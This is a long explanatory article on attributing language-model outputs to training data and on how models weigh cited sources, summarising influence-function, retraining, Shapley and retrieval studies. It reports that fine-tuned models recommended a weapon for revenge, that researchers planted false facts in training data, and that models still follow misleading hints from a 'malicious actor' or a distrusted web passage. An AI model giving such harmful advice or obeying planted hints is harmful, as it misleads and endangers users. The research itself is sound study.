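Only the last passage supports its answer. In the first case, the model may have had no information about Shumye and produced an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian. In the second, Chang and colleagues suspect saturation, because the model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany. The podcast notes appear to be noise.

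For facts that appear in C4 between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40 percent of the top passages supported the answer, and about another 40 percent contained at least part of one of the names involved.

The researchers also ran TrackStar on 1,592 answers they had marked wrong. It found a supporting passage for only 28.5 percent of them, and many of the answers with support were in fact right. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, so "actor" counted as an error. TrackStar misses many supporting passages, so others may have existed. But the top passages suggest that the model was often guessing from partial information, in which case there may be no unreliable source to which the mistake can be traced.

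As the models grew and trained for longer, the passages that TrackStar identified as influential supported the answer more often. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. Their largest model correctly completed only 32.4 percent of the prompts in the wider set of facts, so it is hard to know how far the trend continues.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report what seems to be evidence against this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models. For factual questions, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the model with 7 billion weights and 30 percent of the time for the one with 35 billion.

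These two figures are weak evidence about the effect of model size, though, because each model got 40 questions, of which only 16 were the same, and the researchers chose them so that each model would answer half incorrectly. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so the pages from which a model learned a fact may not have been among them. The figures do show that hundreds of influential documents can fail to contain the answer.

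On arithmetic and algebra questions, Ruis and colleagues almost never found the answer in the 500 most influential documents. The same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of one type, and for questions about slopes they often contained a formula or code for the calculation. A reader could use such a document to check whether a particular line has a slope of 3, though the document doesn't state it.

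### Training with and without the evidence

Neither study established that the models had learned the facts from the passages that state them. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by deleting those passages and retraining. They used small models with GPT-2's design and facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", including only those whose subject and answer appeared together in at least ten sentences.

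1. They trained a model on the full text and checked which facts it had learned. A fact counted only if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative, out of about 32 options on average, in three different wordings.
2. For each learned fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, such as Warsaw and Poland. If a name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it alone.
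3. They trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text.
4. They took the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether influence methods ranked the deleted sentences highly.

The table shows what happened to the learned facts. Common Corpus is a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text.

| Training text | Facts with enough sentences | Learned from the full text | Still learned after the deletion | Lost after the deletion |
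|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 1.3 billion tokens | 309 | 73 | 33 | 40 |
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 113 | 61 | 52 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 659 | 398 | 261 |

Surprisingly, in the two larger experiments, the second model still got more than half of the learned facts right, although random guessing would almost never pass the test. The deletion program probably missed some sentences with unusual spellings or names. But the model could also have used indirect evidence, such as how common each answer is or what it had learned about related facts. For many facts, the training text contained plenty of supporting sentences, but the model would have given the same answer without them.

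Some of the facts may have been lost by chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. In the Wikipedia experiment, the second model got 158 facts right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to interference between facts. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw can stop the model from giving "Warsaw" instead of "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

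For the lost facts, the researchers then ranked a pool of 5 million ordinary sentences together with the deleted ones. They scored each sentence $z$ by comparing its influence on a true statement $s^+$ with its influence on a false version $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

If the true statement is "Paris is in France" and the false one is "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction removes most of the credit a document gets only for resembling the wording of the question.

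On average, the influence methods scored the deleted sentences higher than the others, but at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the larger Common Corpus experiment, and at most 26 percent did in the Wikipedia experiment. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and plain gradient similarity last. The methods sometimes did much better when the target was a narrow grammatical pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", 86 percent of K-FAC's top ten contained the pattern, but for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", only 30 percent did.

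BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, but better on C4. Most of the reversal is due to the subtraction, which cancels every word that the two statements share. BM25 then raises a sentence's score only for containing "France" and lowers it only for containing "Germany", so any sentence about France can rank highly. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the true statement alone.

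They also examined K-FAC's top ten sentences in the Wikipedia experiment. Only 19 percent mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Others used similar wording for a different fact, such as "the capital of" followed by another country. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

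The measure behind the 35 and 26 percent counts a sentence as a hit only if it mentions both names, so these figures are not the share of true causes that the methods found. For rarer names, the researchers had also deleted sentences that mentioned just one, and some of these may have helped the model learn the fact. A hit also doesn't necessarily support the fact. A sentence about trains from Warsaw to the rest of Poland mentions both names but does not say which city is the capital. The retraining shows that, chance aside, the model needed something in the deleted text, but it can't show which sentences.

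### Changing what the score measures

An ordinary influence score measures the effect on one particular answer, including its incidental wording, so it can favour documents that share words with the answer but not its meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a concept inside the model. Let $a(x)$ be the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in that layer that researchers have linked to a concept. The strength of the concept is

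$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

The gradient of $f_v$ then takes the place of the answer's gradient in the influence formula.

They tested this on models that they had fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. One model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief. When the target was a direction for "evil", the top examples concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Models retrained without the new method's top-ranked examples were also less harmful than models retrained without those chosen by ordinary influence functions. On a real collection of assistant conversations, the advantage was smaller, and a method that skips gradients and needs much less computation did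 best.

Kowal and colleagues did not test their approach on facts, and it isn't obvious that it would work for them. A trait such as "evil" appears in thousands of differently worded texts, which makes its direction easier to find. To trace the footbridge's date, researchers would need a direction for one claim about one bridge. They could not use a direction for footbridges in general to distinguish a page that gives 1887 from one that gives 1878.

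Highly ranked examples also may not have the predicted effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models and used influence functions to pick the 2.5 percent of examples that should do most to encourage, or to discourage, declining unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples worked far better than rewriting answers in random ones. The chosen examples therefore mattered in some way, but their scores did not predict the effect of removing them, which is what influence is supposed to mean.

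### Looking for support directly

Someone who only wants evidence for a claim can search for documents that support it, without measuring influence. Li and colleagues designed the DataDignity study to make this search hard. Its ranking program and average results appear in the section on citation from memory. Three language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events. The researchers then added paraphrases of each article, new texts built around the same facts, and decoys, called anti-documents, that delete or change the facts that answer the questions about an article.

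The ranking program turns a model's answer $r$ and each document $D$ into lists of numbers and calculates a similarity score $s(r, D)$. Its training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(r, D^+)}}{e^{s(r, D^+)} + \sum_{D \in N} e^{s(r, D)}}$$

Here $D^+$ is the right document and $N$ is a set of wrong ones, including decoys. The loss falls as the right document's score rises above the others, so the program has to learn to tell an article from its decoy. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

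They also varied how they asked the questions. The table shows how often the top ten included a correct document, averaged over nine models. The middle column is for a second method, which combines text similarity with the target model's internal activity.

| Form of the question | Best of eleven search methods | Similarity plus internal activity | Trained ranking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
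| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The trained program performed best in every row, but it found a correct document for only about one in six indirect questions. Internal activity contributed little in most conditions, and text similarity accounted for about 96 percent of the gain from combining the two signals.

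These figures measure whether a document supports an answer, not whether it caused the answer. The benchmark counts both the original document and a paraphrase as right, although the model trained on both and could have learned the fact from either. The training text also appears to have included the decoys. If so, a model could have learned a changed fact from a decoy, and the benchmark would still count that decoy as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

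### Matching the output word for word

A stricter kind of search looks for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

Its speed comes from a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by halving the search range at each step, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

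Every match the tool reports exists, but small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a ranking measure where 100 means the right source always came first. Each new name breaks the match into short pieces that appear in many files.

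A match proves only that the training text contains these words in this order. The document may not support the claim, as with "It is a myth that the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887", which contains an exact match for "the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887". The document also may not have caused the answer, since thousands of other pages may contain the same phrase, or the model may have put together a common phrase on its own. A long, unusual match is much better evidence of memorised text than a short, common one.

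The matching words may also have little bearing on the model's decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine a 32-billion-weight OLMo model's answers to moral questions, which included its reasoning, a decision and an explanation. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 percent were in the reasoning and only about 1 percent were in the decision. Some imbalance was inevitable because a decision takes fewer words than the reasoning before it. Even so, a reader would learn from a list of matches where some of the phrasing can be found, but very little about why the model decided as it did.

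### From a list of documents to a judgement of sources

Suppose one of these tools returns ten documents stating that the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887. One is the official register and nine are quiz sites. The test on C4 counts a search as a success if any passage in the top ten supports the claim, so the search would still pass if it had found only the quiz sites.

To decide how much weight to give the list, the reader needs to know how often each source gets dates right and whether the ten pages copied one another. None of the scores in this section accounts for either. The list does at least give the reader something to investigate, which the answer alone does not. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that attribution could help users check whether the sources are trustworthy.

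For most widely used chatbots, outsiders can't get even a list of the influential documents. Wührl and colleagues point out that attribution requires openness about training data, which commercial services do not provide. A web search can find pages that support a chatbot's answer, but it can't show whether the model trained on them. Measuring influence also requires the model's weights and a great deal of storage. TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes, and StepFun's released model trained on about 110 times as many tokens as C4 contains. Only the developer of a closed model could trace its answers to particular training documents.

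## Answers that no single document accounts for

Suppose a thousand training documents state that Paris is the capital of France. If a developer removes any one of them and retrains, the model still learns the fact from the other 999. The leave-one-out effect of each document is therefore about zero, yet removing all of them might well make the model lose the fact.

If several training documents are each enough to produce an answer, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so each document's leave-one-out influence is zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has more causes than it needs. Better influence functions would not help, because zero is the correct leave-one-out value.

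### Causes that make no difference

Leave-one-out scores rely on a simple idea of causation, that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two cases that challenge the simple idea. In one, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would have died even if any one of them had not fired, so on the simple view no assassin caused the death. In the other, which philosophers call pre-emption, assassin A fires while assassin B stands ready and holds back on seeing A pull the trigger. A's shot clearly killed the victim, although B would have done so otherwise.

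A thousand documents may each move the weights a little towards the answer "Paris", or the early documents may move them so far that the later ones change almost nothing. In both cases, leave-one-out retraining gives each document an influence of zero.

Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about the simultaneous shots. According to Hitchcock (2007), though, many philosophers take such cases to show that a cause need not make a difference. Andreas and Günther (2022) propose a test that starts from a description that leaves out which events happened, then adds one event and checks whether it brings about the effect. By this test, each assassin's shot is a cause. By analogy, each document would be a cause if it could have taught the model the fact on its own.

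*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) defines degrees of responsibility. If $k$ other things would have to change before an event made the difference, its degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Under this definition, each voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that vote decided the result. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

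### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole effect among the contributors. Picture adding the documents to the training data one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the average improvement when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

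$N$ is the set of $n$ documents, and $v(S)$ measures how well a model trained only on the documents in $S$ reproduces the fact. If any one document is enough, the first document in an ordering gets all the credit. Each of the thousand documents comes first in a thousandth of the orderings, so each gets a thousandth of the credit. Each document's share is the same if the model needs a hundred documents, except that the credit in each ordering goes to the hundredth document.

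The table compares the three measures, assuming that the documents are interchangeable and that the model either knows the fact or doesn't.

| Documents stating the fact | Documents the model needs | Leave-one-out effect | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
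| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1/901 | 1/1,000 |

Only the Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect. They also differ between documents that contribute different amounts. For example, the bridge register might be enough on its own to teach a model when the Tarnbeck footbridge opened, while two vaguer web pages are enough only together. All three documents then have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But of the six orders in which they could be added, the register is the document that first makes the set sufficient in four, and each web page is in one, so the Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

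These shares contain almost no information about credibility. The register gets a larger share because the model learns more from its wording, and a forum post that plainly stated the wrong year could get the same 2/3 of the credit for a wrong answer. A document's share also falls when other documents repeat what it says. If a thousand more websites copied the sentence about Paris, each original document's share would halve, even though none had become less accurate.

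A Shapley share of one thousandth is also different from a one-in-a-thousand chance that a given document was the real source. *Responsibility and blame* gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman bears all the responsibility for the death, but someone who doesn't know which rifle was loaded would assign each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10. The 1/10 reflects uncertainty about which marksman was the cause, whereas a Shapley share can be small even when everyone knows exactly what each document did.

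Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for large models, because they require a separate training run for each subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and each additional document doubles the number.

### Images that survive every single removal

The most thorough test of removing one source at a time comes from image generators. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. They wanted to know how each image would have looked if one source had been missing from the training data, without training a new model for every source.

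They therefore trained an ensemble, a set of separate models whose outputs they averaged at each step. They trained about half of the models on each source, in a combination that no other source shared. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it. The table shows how this would work with six images and four models.

| Image | Components that train on it | Components left after its removal |
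|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Removing A leaves components 3 and 4, which have never processed it, but each of the other five images helped train at least one of them. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Most of the ensembles in the preprint had 22 components, which is enough for 705,432 sources.

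Dai and Gifford then generated an image $y$, switched off each source $s$ in turn, and generated the image again from the same random noise. They defined the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any single removal produced:

$$R(y) = \max_s\; d\,(y,\, y_{-s})$$

where $d$ is a measure of the difference between two images. A small radius means that the image would have looked much the same without any one source.

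They published the full study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

$$R \propto N^{-a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $a$ is a positive constant. If $a$ were 0.5, a hundred times more images would make the radius ten times smaller. Dai and Gifford call this decline "attribution decay."

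An ensemble might hide the effect of a removal, since it has to keep working after losing half of its components. To check this, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, and the radius still shrank as the data grew. It also shrank when they removed the same fraction of the data at every size, and when the models generated images from text prompts. In the preprint, the decline was clear for pixel-by-pixel differences but not under two of the four other measures. MIT reports that the decline in the published study was statistically significant for both pixels and meaning.

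A source could also be a person or an artist. Kaptur, a trade publication on visual technology, describes a model trained on 1,336 artworks that generated an image resembling a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work from the training data changed the image substantially. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones, who made the closest match, left the image essentially unchanged. In models trained on tens of thousands of images, the most similar training image was almost never the one whose removal changed the output most.

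The preprint describes an ensemble that drew handwritten digits using only black and white pixels, with the training digits divided into 190 groups of about 316. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever group the researchers switched off.

### From "no single example" to "no example"

According to MIT, the researchers argue that something can't be responsible for anything if removing it changes nothing. Dai puts it more narrowly, saying that if the output stays the same whichever single piece of data is removed, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. This is reasonable if attribution means finding a source without which the output would have been different.

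Sources can shape an answer together even when no single one accounts for it. In an 11–0 election, removing any one vote would not change the result, but the voters still decided it together. Dai acknowledged in an interview with Yavuz (2026) for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* that the model would not exist if all the artworks were removed.

In the preprint, Dai and Gifford directly tested a larger removal by treating all the images of one digit as a single source. Without that source, the models drew the digit much less often. The results were similar whether they retrained the models or switched off components. A model may not need any particular drawing of a 7, but it needs some to learn the shape.

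A small counterfactual radius can also have two different causes. Many sources may contain the same information, so that each can replace the others, or the output may depend slightly on almost everything in the training data. A model might answer "1887" because forty pages give that date for the Tarnbeck footbridge, or because many footbridges opened around then and 1887 is a good guess. To tell which, a researcher would have to remove all the pages about the footbridge at once. If the model still answered "1887", it was probably guessing.

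Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford tentatively favour redundancy as an explanation. If they are right, deduplication could make outputs easier to attribute because fewer copies would remain to replace a missing one. Text is also often redundant, so there is some reason to expect attribution decay in language models. But the study covers only image diffusion models, and MIT describes its extension to language models as an open question.

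### Removing groups of documents from text models

A developer can also measure the effect of a whole group $S$ by retraining without all of its members at once. Ordinary influence functions estimate this effect by adding up the members' individual scores. This fails for the thousand documents about Paris, because a thousand scores near zero can still add up to very little. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of documents:

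$$f(\theta_{-S}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S$$

Here $u_S$ is the sum of the members' estimated effects on the weights, before dividing by $n$, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. If the documents shift the weights in the same direction, the second term grows with the square of the group's size. As an invented example, if each of a thousand documents adds 0.0001 to the first term and each of the million ordered pairs adds 0.000005 to the second, removing one document would raise the loss by about 0.0001. Removing all thousand would raise it by 5.1, whereas the individual scores add up to only 0.1.

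The new estimate matched retraining better than the ordinary sum did in all six of the researchers' tests on small models. It still assumes that the weights move by the sum of the individual shifts, an assumption that becomes less plausible as the group grows.

For language models, the best evidence comes from removing groups of documents and training again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) took facts that OLMo 2 models had learned during a short stretch of early training, then reran that stretch from its start with certain documents replaced. Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris, lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the models from learning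 the facts, and accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

The larger removal replaced 17 to 44 percent of the documents, so it shows only that the group as a whole mattered. Many of the documents in it may have contributed nothing. The smaller removal also left earlier training untouched, which may explain some of what the models could still answer.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested school and general-knowledge questions, using search methods to choose which documents to replace. Replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highly lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points, more than replacing those chosen by a program that compares meanings. In the TrackStar study, however, individual passages found by BM25 had little effect on the finished model. Documents that seem unimportant one at a time can evidently matter a lot as a group during training.

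### Why common and rare facts may differ

Removing one document affects a model's accuracy on a fact more when few other documents state that fact. In the experiment with invented facts described earlier, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If each tenfold increase added 10 percentage points, removing one of ten documents would lower accuracy by about 0.46 points, and removing one of a thousand would lower it by about 0.004 points.

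This pattern doesn't hold for the rarest facts. If a fact appears once and the model never learns it, removing the document also changes nothing. An effect of zero may therefore mean that the model has a thousand other sources for the fact, or that it never learned it. Single documents should matter most for facts that appear just often enough for the model to learn them.

To test facts that only a few training examples support, *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false statements in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each planted fact and retraining made the models repeat the falsehoods less often. Removing so few examples would probably not make a model forget that Paris is in France.

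Common facts also survive in places that a removal program does not search. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed sentences about 500 facts from Persian text in different ways, then used the text to continue training a model that already knew English. They then asked the model to choose the right answer from five plausible options in Persian.

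| Persian text used in training | Share of that text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None, English model only | | 26.0% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming a subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Random removal did no harm, so the losses came from removing the facts, not from having less text. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model could still learn some facts after the narrower removal because the subject and the answer appeared in neighbouring sentences.

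Even after researchers removed every Persian sentence about a subject, the model could still draw on the English text. When the English text mentioned the subject between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model got 46 to 51 percent of the facts it knew in English right in Persian too. With fewer than 1,000 mentions, it did little better than a model with no Persian training. The model had only 572 million weights, and larger ones may transfer more between languages.

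A model can also reproduce a passage word for word when its training data contained no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages that a model could recite from its training data, then trained new models from scratch on the rest. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages word for word. They checked a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the remaining data. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could complete only about 1 percent, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

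### Choosing the group

There is a good case for scoring publishers instead of pages, because a publisher has a track record that a single page lacks. A developer deciding whether to license or exclude a source also needs to know the combined effect of all its pages. *GUDA* (2026) defines influence at this group level for image generators, by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without a whole group, such as an artistic style.

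Dai and Gifford's ensembles could measure such effects exactly, but only if someone chose the groups of sources before training. Removing one source switches off half of the components, leaving about a quarter after two unrelated sources are removed and about 3 percent after five, or less than one component out of 22. A researcher who decides after training to remove a hundred websites would usually have no components left.

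An answer can also remain overdetermined after documents are grouped. Suppose the register and forty quiz pages all date the Tarnbeck footbridge to 1887, and any one of these pages is enough to teach the model the date. If one company owns all the quiz pages, the model would still learn the date after either publisher's pages were removed. The register's Shapley share is 1/41 if the units are pages and 1/2 if they are publishers, although the model and its training data are the same in both cases.

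If the company copied the date from the register, both publishers depend on a single investigation, and it makes sense to group the register's entry with all its copies. Removing that group would remove the date from the training data. The grouping would also let a reader check one origin instead of forty-one pages. But to form the group, the developer would need to know who copied whom.

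## How models weigh sources they can read

A model with the documents in its prompt can at least compare their wording, dates and publishers. Many chatbots now get documents this way, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant text when someone asks a question. It usually works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. A chatbot that searches the web uses a search engine's index instead.
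2. When a question arrives, the program finds the passages that match it best, either by shared words or by similar meaning.
3. The program puts those passages into the model's prompt, often with a number, a title and a web address for each.
4. The model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each claim.

The register's web address can therefore reach the model along with the sentence about 1887, and the reader can follow a link to check the claim. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) explain that Claude's software gives each chunk of retrieved text an ID, which the model can cite and the reader sees as a link. They also mention a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which over 30 percent of answers from search-enabled models gave no source.

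Retrieval doesn't ensure that sources are good. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary ranking treats documents as equally valid whatever their origin. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested how models search for information. For simple factual questions, 77 percent of the web sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved were highly credible, compared with 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63 percent for Gemini 3.1. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes NewsGuard's audit of 168 chatbot answers about elections. In the audit, 48.2 percent of answers cited a partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

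Since poor sources will often end up in the prompt, a lot depends on how much weight the model gives them.

### How far a source should move a belief

Suppose the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in one of four years, and a source names 1887. The source is right with probability $r$, and when it is wrong it picks one of the other three years at random. If the bridge did open in 1887, the source names that year with probability $r$. If it opened in another year, the source names 1887 with probability $(1-r)/3$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 1887 by the ratio of the two:

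$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The table applies this to a reader who was 50 percent sure of 1887 beforehand.

| How often the source is right | Odds multiplied by | Probability of 1887 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 98% |
| 70% | 7 | 88% |
| 25% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1/3 | 25% |

A source that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than picking one of the four years at random, so its answer should not change the probability of any year. If a source is right only 10 percent of the time, its choice of 1887 should make that year less likely.

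*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a general version of the rule that also includes how likely a source is to make each error. For example, a clerk might be right 70 percent of the time but write 1887 whenever he misdates a bridge from 1878. His report of 1887 should then multiply the odds of 1887 against 1878 by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of 7.

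### Advice from a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared three small reasoning models with this standard. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other versions, the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". Each model answered every question hundreds of times with and without the hint, which let the researchers measure the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer:

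$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}}{1-p_{\text{hint}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{no hint}}}{1-p_{\text{no hint}}}$$

The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had almost equal influence. In versions of Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion raised an answer's log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to take its probability from 50 percent to 88 percent. To justify that shift, the dog would have to be right about 71 percent of the time.

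Someone who mentions their dog's opinion may be hinting at their own, so Guo and colleagues also stated the source's accuracy outright, at nine levels from 0 to 100 percent. Both models still shifted towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25 percent, and even when it was zero, meaning the suggestion was certainly wrong. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should increase the shift by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

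The models could lower the probability of an answer when the prompt plainly denied it. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44, enough to increase its probability from 50 to 61 percent. When the researchers put a hint inside a mock web passage and added a warning not to trust it, the warning reduced the hint's effect but did not eliminate it.

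Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny model equally for following hints from an informative source and from a useless one, and it came to follow both. They couldn't check whether something similar had happened to Qwen or Gemma, because they didn't have those models' training records. The models they tested have only 2 to 4 billion weights, and a much larger one may use a source's stated accuracy correctly.

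Bayes' rule also requires a model to give its earlier view full weight. Kawada and Kellis found that, on arithmetic questions, models gave it less, behaving as if they had raised their earlier odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 before adding the new evidence. At a power of 0.4, odds of 9 to 1 count as only 2.4 to 1. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the power was close to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. Their models reasoned at length before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of each answer directly, so reasoning may help a model give its earlier view full weight. But the two experiments also used different models and questions.

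### Which labels carry weight

Web pages don't state how often they are right, so a model usually has to estimate this from a name or a type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* tested whether the type matters, using 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Schuster, Gautam and Markert created 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, person or social media user and measured the change:

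$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Here $A$ is the answer in one of the tables. Since everything was fictional, the models couldn't rely on stored facts or a real newspaper's reputation.

Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. This order is a sensible default, but the experiment didn't make the government agencies more accurate than the social media users, so it can't show whether the preferences were too strong or too weak.

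An expert label has a similar effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how one, three, five or nine others had answered. The others all gave the same answer, which was right half the time by design. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
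|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong without advice. The models also had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time, and deferring to nine experts who agree is usually wise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the label matters than that models defer too much.

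Models are much worse at telling which of two real news sites is more reliable. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named site gave a different figure and asked again. They used 132 sites whose reliability scores came from earlier research that combined several ratings. When two sites made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The size of the change barely correlated with a site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). GPT-5 was best at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it, but newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites.

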